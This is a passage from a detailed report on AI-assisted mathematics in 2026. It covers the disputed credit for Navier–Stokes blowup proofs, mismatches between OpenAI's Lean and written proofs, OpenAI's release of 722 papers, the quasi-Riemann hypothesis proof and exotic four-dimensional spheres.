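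It is unknown how often the model would find this step again. Anthropic could give the same two sets of instructions to a hundred fresh copies and report how many find each step. It could also disclose how many other famous problems its staff tried in this way. The case shows that a model can find such a step without mathematical help, but without those figures, a user who offers only encouragement cannot tell how often to expect one.

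## The Navier–Stokes equations and the dispute over human and machine contributions

The origins of the Navier–Stokes result are harder to establish than those of the zeta function proof, where readers can trace each step to a particular subagent. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the motion of fluids such as water and air. The night before, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had published closely related results, reached with heavy use of AI. Two mathematicians who worked largely without AI, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had spent years developing the method behind those results. Alpöge and Buckmaster disagree with OpenAI about how much the company gained from hearing of their project.

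### Blowup, with and without an external force

Let u be the velocity of the fluid at each point and time, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (internal friction) and f an external force, such as gravity. The Navier–Stokes equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇ · u = 0

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side is the sum of the forces on it. The term νΔu is friction, which evens out differences in velocity between neighbouring parcels. The second equation means that each parcel keeps its volume. With no friction (ν = 0), these become the Euler equations.

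A solution blows up in finite time if it starts out smooth, with derivatives of every order, and then a quantity such as its speed becomes infinite at a definite moment. Fast growth alone is not enough. If a quantity y starts at 1 and grows at the rate y, then y = eᵗ, which is finite at every time. If it grows at the rate y², then y = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. The term (u · ∇)u similarly multiplies the velocity by its own rate of change, so a fast flow can speed itself up. Friction counteracts this, but nobody knew whether it always prevents blowup in three dimensions.

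Allowing an external force changes the problem, because anyone can then write down a flow that blows up, substitute it into the equations and define the force as whatever is left over. Usually that force also becomes infinite, so the result is not interesting. The hard part is making the infinite terms cancel so that the force stays smooth even at the moment of blowup.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which in 2000 offered $1 million for a solution, accepts a proof of any of four statements. A is the claim that smooth solutions always exist in unbounded space when there is no force, and B is the same claim for space that repeats periodically. C and D are the claims that some smooth starting flow and smooth force lead to a breakdown, in unbounded space and periodic space respectively. Proving C does not refute A, because A does not allow a force.

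Each result in this table is a proof that some smooth starting flow blows up in finite time.

| Date in 2026 | Who announced it | Equations | External force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Porous-medium, Boussinesq and three-dimensional Euler | Smooth |
| 8 September | OpenAI | Three-dimensional Euler | None |
| 8 September | OpenAI | Three-dimensional Navier–Stokes (statements C and D) | Smooth |
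| 20 November | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu | Three-dimensional Euler | None |
| 20 November | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Three-dimensional Navier–Stokes | None |

The porous-medium equation describes fluid seeping through material such as sand, and the Boussinesq equations describe fluid that moves because some of it is lighter than the rest.

Most specialists care more about the version without an external force. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that OpenAI had settled the Clay problem but that "the most important problem is unsolved". Córdoba told Howlett that including a force makes sense because every known fluid is under one. That is true, but the forces in these proofs are far more contrived than gravity.

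### How repeated corrections create a singularity

According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, most researchers were looking for blowup with computer simulations when Martínez-Zoroa, then Córdoba's doctoral student, developed a method that needed no computer. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, summarises it with an abstract equation N(u) = f, where N stands for everything in the equation except the force. Suppose a flow u₁ needs the force f₁. The aim is to find a rapidly oscillating correction u₂ such that

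N(u₁ + u₂) = f₁ + f₂

where u₂ becomes large but the extra force f₂ stays very small. Repeating this infinitely often can make the flow singular while the total force remains well behaved.

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa (2024), in *Finite time singularities of smooth solutions for the 2D incompressible porous media*, carried this out for the porous-medium equation:

1. Start with a smooth flow in which heavier fluid lies above lighter fluid near one point. This arrangement is unstable, so small disturbances grow exponentially.
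2. Add a small, rapidly oscillating ripple, concentrated much closer to that point. At so small a scale the existing flow looks almost linear, which makes it possible to calculate what the ripple will do.
3. Let the existing flow amplify the ripple until the density near the point changes with height much more steeply than before.
4. Treat the result as the existing flow and add a finer ripple. It grows faster, because the density is now steeper. Repeat without end.
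5. Assign the errors left by the approximations to the external force.

Infinitely many rounds can fit into a finite time if they get shorter quickly enough. If the first takes half a second, the next a quarter and so on, they all finish within one second.

The hard part is keeping the force smooth. Each differentiation of a ripple such as sin(Kx) multiplies its size by K. If K is 1,000 and an error has a height of one millionth, its first derivative reaches 0.001, its second 1 and its third 1,000. The errors must therefore shrink faster than any power of K grows. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa achieved this by using more accurate approximations for finer ripples. They also turned the errors that were still too large into further corrections to the flow.

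For the three-dimensional Euler equations, they had managed only a rough force, one with few derivatives. *Finite time blow-up for the hypodissipative Navier Stokes equations* (Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng, 2024) also used a rough force to obtain blowup for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened friction. The remaining task was to get blowup with a smooth force for the equations people most wanted to understand.

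### What Alpöge and Buckmaster added

Alpöge and Buckmaster found a variant of the method that also gives a smooth force for the Boussinesq and Euler equations. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) describes their Euler construction as one in which earlier layers of the flow amplify finer oscillations, and very accurate corrections control the error that becomes the force. The main design is therefore still that of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster credited them with the ideas that made the attack possible and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal.

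The pair had worked on the project for about a year, mainly with Claude and Codex. Progress was slow until 15 August, when they obtained the Euler result, and they had a Lean proof a week later. Buckmaster wrote that the first language-model proof Alpöge sent was "the most horrendous I have ever read". That suggests a model wrote the first complete argument, though it does not show who thought of the steps that made the force smooth. People had clearly chosen the problem and the approach.

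The two mathematicians then spent weeks trying to understand and rewrite the proof. They published before they had finished because they believed OpenAI knew of their progress. Buckmaster apologised that one of the three papers could "only be described as AI slop". Tao learned the main ideas from Buckmaster in a half-hour phone call. The two mathematicians also believed they had a result for Navier–Stokes with weakened friction, but held it back because its Lean check was unfinished. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarked that mathematicians were starting to use Lean as a timestamp, to claim a theorem before they could explain it.

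### What OpenAI's agents built

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Clay problems. Its staff then set a new internal model to work on all the open Clay problems and some easier questions. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations and proved that solutions can blow up without a force.

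The staff then moved agents from the other Clay problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce the Lean version. The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes, roughly 4,000 times as many as Claude used on the zeta function. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, told Quanta that the computing cost several million dollars.

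The proof in OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* starts with a fluid at rest and describes a vortex that spirals inward while fluid escapes along its axis. If τ is the time left before the singularity, the radius of the vortex shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its speed grows slightly faster than τ^(−1/2). With a millionth of a unit of time left, the vortex has about a thousandth of its original radius, and the fluid in it moves about a thousand times as fast. The energy of the vortex still falls towards zero because its volume shrinks so quickly.

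The vortex nearly satisfies the equations by itself, but the forces do not balance in the ring where it joins the calmer fluid outside. An external force that made up the difference would become infinite. OpenAI's model filled the ring with oscillating pulses. A tiny external force starts each pulse, which the surrounding flow then amplifies. The pulses carry momentum from place to place and together cancel the infinite part of the imbalance. Further corrections remove the other singular errors, and what remains is smooth and serves as the external force.

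### How much the proofs have in common

Quanta wrote that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* described OpenAI's Navier–Stokes method as similar to Alpöge and Buckmaster's, though Bubeck said the company's Euler proof used a totally different method. OpenAI maintains that its proofs "differ significantly" from the pair's.

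In both methods, an external force absorbs whatever the construction fails to cancel, and an existing flow amplifies finer and finer oscillations. But the oscillations serve different purposes. In Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's older method, each oscillation becomes the flow that drives the next, and the singularity comes from all the oscillations together. Their method needs each oscillation's effect on itself to be small. In OpenAI's proof, the vortex already produces the singularity, and the pulses are useful because they have a large effect on the surrounding flow. OpenAI's paper cites earlier work by Sara Daneri and László Székelyhidi that used oscillations in this way.

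The proof therefore looks like a recombination of ideas that shares part of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy, rather than a completion of their construction. The idea most likely to have come from them is pursuing blowup with a smooth force, which very few other people were attempting. However, the Clay problem had listed that option since 2000, and OpenAI says it gave each of the problem's four statements to separate groups of agents.

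The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, so they may have found the earlier papers there. OpenAI's paper lists 16 references, none of them to work by Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. A paper on blowup with an external force should have mentioned their work even if the agents never used it.

Nine days after the announcement, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force. Howlett reports that the blowup disappears without it, so settling the unforced version needed a different idea.

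### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster published a statement with the September papers. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, he wrote that news of the pair's work had reached OpenAI the previous week, and that the company then concentrated on the version with a force. He doubted that a model given only the problem statement would choose such an unusual route within days.

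The pair had also put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster asked whether the company had trained its model on those sessions and wrote that he got no answer. He added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone.

OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort and that the rumour turned out to be about Alpöge and Buckmaster. It says it believed they had solved Navier–Stokes itself, and contacted them after finishing its own proof to offer a joint announcement. According to the company, neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It cannot rule out that "de-identified data" from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It recognises their priority for the Euler equations with a force and does not intend to claim the Clay prize.

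The accounts conflict most sharply over phone calls on 6 September. Buckmaster wrote that OpenAI proposed that he alone write a paper presenting its Navier–Stokes result, and that Bubeck wanted Alpöge left out. When Buckmaster threatened to go public, he wrote, someone asked why he would ruin his career. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Forkast.

OpenAI admits that the rumour influenced it, as Buckmaster claims, and the timing supports this. The timing does not show that any mathematics leaked. But a rumour of success is useful in itself, because it suggests that the problem is worth an enormous amount of computing. Gowers similarly thought that the advice to look for a counterexample was an unusually valuable hint for the unit distance problem. Dated prompts and full transcripts could show when and why the agents turned to the forced version. Only an audit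 of the training data could settle the question about Codex.

OpenAI's staff did more than early reports of a single prompt suggested. They chose the problems, assigned the variants, moved agents to the most promising one and supplied the Euler solution. They also used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group of agents and pass them to the others. OpenAI says that the agents produced those ideas and that no person supplied a mathematical step. The paper names only "OpenAI" as its author. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) objects that this hides what the staff and the agents each contributed.

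For other mathematicians, the practical question is whether they can safely use a company's models on unpublished work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) presented this trust as the main issue.

### Tao's worry about losing the problem

On 3 September, before either announcement, Tao had raised a different concern, that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. The answer has little direct practical value, since engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well their simulations work. Mathematicians valued the problem largely because they expected to learn new ideas while solving it.

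After Alpöge and Buckmaster published, Tao praised their work but repeated that solving such problems is "only a proxy goal" for understanding. Specialists quickly studied the machine's argument and learned something general from it when they proved that OpenAI's method needs its force. This is some evidence against the worst outcome. It is too early to tell whether the solution has discouraged people from developing other ideas about the problem.

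### A Lean proof that differs from the written proof

Lean confirmed OpenAI's theorem, but not necessarily the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, point out that a program translating a proof into Lean usually keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. This procedure does not guarantee that the final argument matches the original.

They demonstrated this with an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have trusted the incorrect original.

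Bastounis and colleagues then found two mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof:

- One estimate limits the size of a solution's first m derivatives. The written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of the input to do this, while the Lean proof needs m + 5.
- Another estimate limits the effect of pressure. The written bound depends on the size of the local velocity, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply the velocity changes. The arguments for the two bounds differ as well.

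*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes this as a dispute about whether the Lean statement captures the intended theorem. Bastounis and colleagues make the narrower point that the written proof should be reviewed as carefully as any other. They accept that Lean shows the theorem to be correct, and they take no position on whether the written proof is wrong.

The mismatches do not invalidate the theorem, because the Lean proof succeeds with its own versions of the estimates. But they matter to people who want to learn from the paper. A mathematician who uses the stronger derivative estimate in another problem cannot rely on the Lean proof for it, because Lean checked only the weaker one. Few readers will compare the two proofs in full, since the Lean code is about 230,000 lines long.

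Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. No program can therefore guarantee a faithful translation of every text, but the result does not prevent people from checking a particular paper.

### Blowup without a force

OpenAI's September proof for the Euler equations was the first of the year's results on a three-dimensional fluid with neither a force nor a boundary. Chen and Hou had earlier proved blowup in a cylinder, where the wall helps create the singularity. *Stable Singularity of the Euler Equations on R^3 without forcing* (2026), posted on 7 September by Anima Anandkumar's team at Caltech, presented evidence for blowup without a wall. The team trained a neural network to find an approximate solution, then refined that solution so that they could bound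 its errors. This is the first part of a strategy for proving that an exact solution lies nearby.

On 20 November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu released their own proof for the unforced Euler equations. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, described it as human-readable and noted that it also had a Lean version. The three authors had used AI heavily, but this time they published an explanation along with the formal proof.

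Within hours of Alpöge's announcement about the Riemann hypothesis, he and Buckmaster posted a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an external force, the version of the problem that most specialists had wanted to settle. The proof first uses a computer to find an approximate solution that repeats its pattern at ever smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution exists close to it. Tao called this one of the expected paths to the result, so the general approach came from earlier human work, although Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had taken a different one.

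Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that the paper has 79 pages and the accompanying Lean library has about 600,000 lines. Tao thought the general strategy was clear but the paper still needed work to become a properly written proof. As of late November, Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet released the main numerical calculation, so other mathematicians could not repeat the whole argument.

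## OpenAI's release of hundreds of results, most from one prompt

On 6 October 2026, a month after its Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased internal model. About 10,000 agents had worked on the Navier–Stokes proof, but the company said that most of the new results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

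If the model received only one prompt, no expert corrected it along the way. But a prompt can contain a hint or even the decisive step, as in the dictated version of the domino proof. Whoever picks the problems also contributes, because a good choice makes success more likely.

### Who chose the problems

Mathematicians had posed the problems, some many decades ago, and OpenAI chose which ones to try. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company tried about 4,000. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, promises statistics on the attempts but does not say who compiled the list or what criteria they used. Two days after the release, Henry Wilton complained in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that OpenAI had not explained how it selected the problems.

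How to interpret the success rate depends on how the problems were chosen. If the staff took every open problem from certain published lists, the rate reflects the model's ability to solve the problems on those lists. But if specialists picked problems that looked solvable, their judgment accounts for part of the success.

An earlier announcement shows how much a well-chosen list of problems can help. In August, OpenAI presented ten results without saying how many other problems it had tried. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Alpöge said that the public version of Claude Fable reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, using a generic prompt and no internet access. The prompt apparently contained no mathematical help. But OpenAI had left out every problem that its model failed to solve, so Fable worked only on problems that a language model could manage.

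Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten of the October results. For the others, readers cannot tell whether the model received only the problem or also advice, such as which answer to expect. Of the 372 results, 78 are counterexamples, and it would help to know whether any of their prompts advised the model to look for one, since that can be a valuable hint, as in the unit distance problem.

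### How many attempts succeeded

Unlike most earlier announcements, this one included the number of attempts. The table is based on Leech and colleagues' count from four days after the release.

| | Number | Share of problems tried |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | About 4,000 | 100% |
| Problems with some result | 372 | 9% |
| Problems fully solved, according to OpenAI | About 234 | 6% |
| Problems solved in special cases | About 100 | 2.5% |

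Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) later gave the number of results as 377. The 9 percent is higher than the 2.5 percent that DeepMind's formal search achieved on Erdős problems, but the two sets of problems differ too much to compare directly. Some of OpenAI's problems were certainly hard. Ninety of the 372 appear on a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, although AI systems compiled that list.

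OpenAI says the average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. The Navier–Stokes agents used about 130 billion tokens, at least 6,500 times as many as the average result.

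These figures suggest that the model itself mattered more than a large team of agents or an expert's advice. An anecdote from Xiaolei Wu suggests the same. Wu saw almost all the major open problems in group theory on OpenAI's list, including whether Thompson's group F is amenable, which roughly means that one can take averages over the group consistently. Wu had tried that problem many times with ChatGPT, a public model, and guessed that the attempts failed because the model was older or used too few tokens. OpenAI's internal model solved it, probably without help from a specialist like Wu.

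### Checking 722 papers

About 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

The papers also depend on each other. One settles whether any algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other results from the same release, which nobody had yet confirmed. An error in either could invalidate the proof.

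The withdrawals and repairs concern mistakes, not results that someone had already proved. Given the experience with the Erdős problems, a release of this size very likely contains some rediscoveries. Finding them takes longer when papers leave out earlier work. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) wrote that OpenAI's papers can be hard to understand and have incomplete citations. They set up a public site where anyone from students to professors can help rewrite the papers.

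Roman Sauer found his own technique in the solutions to problems 207 and 335, two problems he thought "could not be farther apart". The technique replaces a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in another. Both papers appear in the two solutions, which Sauer called "deeply creative". The model seems to have recombined known ideas in both cases, but Sauer had not thought of either use.

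Outsiders cannot rerun the prompts because OpenAI has not released the model. An advisory group of mathematicians had asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI followed some of the group's other advice but rejected this request, saying it needs to keep evaluating its models. It also says it is working on releasing the model behind these results.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

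The best-known result in the release is a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jared Duker Lichtman called the proof the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI said the proof did not come from its standard single-prompt procedure, and they infer that it took much more than three hours of computing.

The theorem states that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the critical line, so none has a real part below 1/8 either. The same bound of 7/8 holds for all Dirichlet L-functions, which are variants of the zeta function with repeating coefficients. An example is

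1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

which helps to compare how many primes leave remainder 1 and how many leave remainder 3 when divided by 4.

Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region that narrows with height. The classical version of this region is about 1/(5.6 log t) wide at height t. At height 10¹⁰⁰, that is less than 0.001, while the new region is 0.125 wide at every height. Other theorems, including recent work by Larry Guth and James Maynard, limited how many zeros could lie to the right of a given line but did not rule out all of them.

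For primes, the theorem means that no wave in the formula for ψ(x) can grow faster than x^(7/8). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this also limits the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x. For x = 10²⁴:

| | Size |
|---|---|
| Number of primes below x | 1.8 × 10²² |
| Error limit with 7/8, x^(7/8) | 10²¹ |
| Error limit with the full Riemann hypothesis, x^(1/2) | 10¹² |

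The limit from the new theorem is a billion times as large as the one from the full hypothesis. But relative to x, it shrinks by a factor of 10 whenever x grows by a factor of 10⁸, whereas the limits known before October shrank more slowly than any fixed power of x. Many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis only need the error to be smaller than x by a factor of some fixed power of x. This helps explain why Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta that "the vast majority of consequences" of the hypothesis already follow from the weaker version.

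One consequence is that there are no Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical real zeros of Dirichlet L-functions very close to 1. Number theorists had spent decades working around the possibility that they exist.

### One average estimated in two ways

To see how one can exclude zeros, consider the reciprocal of the zeta function:

1/ζ(s) = 1 − 1/2ˢ − 1/3ˢ − 1/5ˢ + 1/6ˢ − …

The coefficients are the values of the Möbius function μ(n), which is 1 if n is a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if it is a product of an odd number of different primes, and 0 if any prime occurs more than once. Wherever ζ(s) is zero, 1/ζ(s) is infinite. If the sum of μ(n) up to x always stays below a constant times x^σ in size, then 1/ζ(s) is finite to the right of σ, so ζ(s) has no zeros there.

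It is hard to control such sums without already knowing where the zeros are. OpenAI's model did this using Gauss sums, which are sums of waves whose values depend on remainders. For example, for a prime p, one can add up cos(2πn³/p) for every n from 0 to p − 1. When p is 7, the cubes leave remainders 0, 1, 1, 6, 1, 6 and 6 when divided by 7, and the total is about 4.74. Ernst Kummer studied these totals in the nineteenth century, and cubic Gauss sums are their complex-number version.

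The connection with the Möbius function is easiest to see in a later proof, *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ(i)* (Ji, 2026), which uses fourth powers instead of cubes. If c has no repeated prime factor, the square of its Gauss sum is |c|² times μ(c), apart from simple factors of absolute value 1. An average built from Gauss sums can therefore contain a sum of Möbius values, and mathematicians can estimate Gauss sums without relying on the zeros.

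Xu and Sang (2026), in *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, and Liu (2026), in *Improved Zero-Free Half-Planes for the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, both explain OpenAI's proof as a comparison of two estimates for the same quantity:

1. Take a smoothed average of the coefficients of the cubic theta function, a function that Samuel Patterson constructed in 1977 and whose coefficients involve cubic Gauss sums. A number Z controls the length of the average.
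2. Estimate the average directly. The theta function has a symmetry that turns some long sums into shorter ones, and this shows that the average is at most about Z^(3/16).
3. Rewrite the same average using Poisson summation, which turns a sum over points into a sum over frequencies. One of the resulting terms contains 1/L(s), where L is the L-function whose zeros are in question. A zero with real part β makes this term grow like Z^(β − 11/16).
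4. Show that all the other terms are smaller.
5. Compare the two estimates. They are compatible only if β − 11/16 is at most 3/16, so β is at most 7/8.

For example, a zero with real part 0.9 would produce a term of about Z^0.2125, which is larger than the direct limit, Z^0.1875, once Z is big enough.

Most of the work is in step 4. The other terms contain reciprocals of other L-functions, whose zeros could also cause trouble. The proof therefore treats a whole family of L-functions together and assumes, for contradiction, that their zeros come arbitrarily close to some line to the right of 7/8, with none beyond it. A zero near that line would force two sums to be unusually large at the same time, and estimates of their average size show that this can happen for only a few members of the family. These exceptions are too rare to spoil the comparison, so all the zeros must lie at least a fixed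 distance to the left of the line, which contradicts the assumption.

The family belongs to the number field ℚ(√−3), which consists of all numbers a + b√−3 with a and b rational. This field contains the cube roots of 1, which are used to define cubic Gauss sums. Its zeta function is the ordinary one multiplied by a Dirichlet L-function. Any zero of the ordinary zeta function to the right of 7/8 would therefore also be a zero of the field's zeta function, which the theorem for the family rules out.

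The model reached 7/8 in two stages. The basic average gives a limit of 11/12. Including products of selected primes in the average improves this to

11/12 − ℓ/4

where ℓ measures the total length of the primes. OpenAI's paper uses ℓ = 1/6, which gives 7/8. The first stage is still necessary, because the second one uses its conclusion to count the exceptions.

### What specialists called new

Almost every tool in the proof comes from earlier work by human mathematicians. Roger Heath-Brown and Patterson used the theta function in 1979 to study Kummer's totals. Patterson had conjectured that these totals lean slightly towards positive values, and Alexander Dunn and Radziwiłł posted a proof in September 2021. IFLScience quotes Dunn recalling that he came to the office at five in the morning for four or five months to work on the proof. Xu and Sang trace part of the background of OpenAI's argument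 to the summation formulas that Dunn and Radziwiłł developed for cubic Gauss sums.

Dunn and Radziwiłł's proof assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which places the nontrivial zeros of a much wider class of functions on the critical line, so few people would have looked there for a way to prove part of the hypothesis itself. According to Quanta, mathematicians had long expected even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to require new concepts. Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, wrote that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the full hypothesis.

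After studying the proof with other number theorists, Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Leech and colleagues mention a new sieve, a tool for bounding averages over many cases, but add that the paper presents its main contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. They also quote one reader who called its originality "nothing much".

These judgments are consistent about the proof's ingredients but differ on how much credit combining them deserves. The proof was new to the field, and the decisive step was probably choosing an average that contains 1/L(s) but can be estimated without it. Dunn and Radziwiłł were among the people best placed to find that step, but neither had published it, so the combination is hard to call routine, even though the proof does not appear to contain any new theory.

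The experts' role is clearer after the proof than before it. Liu retells the 199-page argument in about 30 pages, leaving the full proofs of some estimates to the original. Lean checked the main theorem, and Leech and colleagues report that someone outside the company repeated the check. The formal statement is nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so a mistranslation is unlikely. Liu notes that the Lean proof does not cover the applications later in OpenAI's paper.

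It is less clear whether anyone at OpenAI, such as a number theorist, pointed the model towards cubic Gauss sums or whether the model chose them itself. The paper lists no individual authors, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a spokesperson told the magazine the paper was "the result of work from everyone at OpenAI".

### Improvements within weeks

Other mathematicians soon used the argument, which is good evidence that they could understand it and that it applied beyond a single calculation.

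| Paper | No zeros with real part above | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.875 | |
| Liu | 0.8749570 | Better values for the existing parameters, and a wider range for one of them |
| Xu and Sang | 0.8748867 | A new estimate for part of step 4 |
| Ji | 0.9983333 | Fourth powers instead of cubes, in a different number field |

Liu's paper is dated 10 October, four days after the release. Its first improvement increases the length ℓ by 1/10,000 and checks that the other terms remain small enough. Liu then looked for the best parameters and proved that no choice could do better without stronger estimates. AI also contributed to this quick response. Codex helped search for better bounds and draft the paper, and Claude helped audit it. Liu also provided a Lean proof.

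Xu and Sang strengthened one of the estimates. OpenAI's proof bounded some of the remaining terms one at a time, while Xu and Sang bounded their average, which allowed longer products of primes. Their result assumes the estimates in OpenAI's paper, so it extends the proof but does not independently check it.

The numerical gains are tiny. Xu and Sang moved the boundary about 0.03 percent of the way from 7/8 to 1/2. This small gain and Liu's proof that tuning the parameters has a limit suggest that small refinements were not going to prove the full Riemann hypothesis.

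Ji's proof has the weakest boundary, 599/600, but gives better evidence that the idea can be reused. OpenAI's two papers on the subject relied on special features of ℚ(√−3), while Ji worked with the Gaussian integers, which required different Gauss sums. In place of the theta function, the proof uses a Kubota series, which is built from these Gauss sums and has a symmetry of its own. To make the paper shorter and easier to read, Ji studies only one zeta function and takes a count of possible zeros from an existing theorem by de Faveri. At x = 10²⁴, x^(599/600) is only about 9 percent smaller than x, so the result gives little information about primes of that size. It still proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which requires only some fixed boundary below 1.

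*A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) states OpenAI's theorem as an assumption, so that the paper's own argument would still be valid if the theorem turned out to be false. The constant Λ is zero exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true, and a strip without zeros helps limit how large Λ can be.

In November Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which goes beyond these boundaries for the zeta function. The proof uses an argument from OpenAI's release.

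### Exotic spheres in four dimensions

OpenAI's next major result came in six papers dated 4 December 2026. GeekRadar (2026), in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, reported that an internal model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The main result has a Lean proof.

The four-dimensional sphere is the set of points at distance 1 from a centre in five-dimensional space. Topologists ask whether they can match another space with it point by point. A continuous matching keeps nearby points near each other but may have creases. A smooth matching has no creases in either direction, so calculus works the same way on both spaces. The conjecture was that any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. The model constructed counterexamples, known as exotic spheres.

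John Milnor found the first exotic spheres, in seven dimensions, in 1956. In four dimensions, Michael Freedman settled the continuous version of the Poincaré conjecture in 1982, and mathematicians soon found exotic versions of ordinary flat space. These results left open the smooth version of the conjecture in four dimensions, which is separate from the three-dimensional problem that Perelman solved.

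Topologists already had ways to build candidates for exotic four-dimensional spheres. In 1962 Herman Gluck described cutting out a neighbourhood of a knotted two-dimensional sphere and gluing it back with a twist. Sylvain Cappell and Julius Shaneson introduced another family of candidates in 1976. Specialists later proved that many of these candidates were ordinary spheres. They had no test for the others, because the standard quantities that distinguish four-dimensional spaces give no useful information about them.

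A disproof therefore needs both a candidate and a way to show that it is not the ordinary sphere. If the model started from one of the known families, its originality lies mainly in the test. If it also devised a new construction, it contributed more. In either case, topologists supplied the question and decades of work on candidates. The Lean proof establishes that exotic spheres exist, but we would need to see the prompts to know whether OpenAI's staff suggested a candidate or a test.

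## The Riemann hypothesis, proved by an expert working with Claude

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis began with an argument from OpenAI's October release. On 20 November 2026 he announced that he and Claude had proved that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function lies on the critical line, and that the method also works for all Dirichlet L-functions. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, but no written proof.

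The note is the main evidence of who found what. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of it. Alpöge's employer, Anthropic, benefits when people credit Claude. Maier points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the announcement came a day after the company's stock-market debut, although Alpöge denied any cynical motive. Claude also compiled the note's timeline, and Alpöge warned that his descriptions of the steps he understood least might make no sense. Still, he credits different steps to OpenAI's model, himself and Claude, and the timeline's first date matches OpenAI's release.

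### Six weeks of work after months of collaboration

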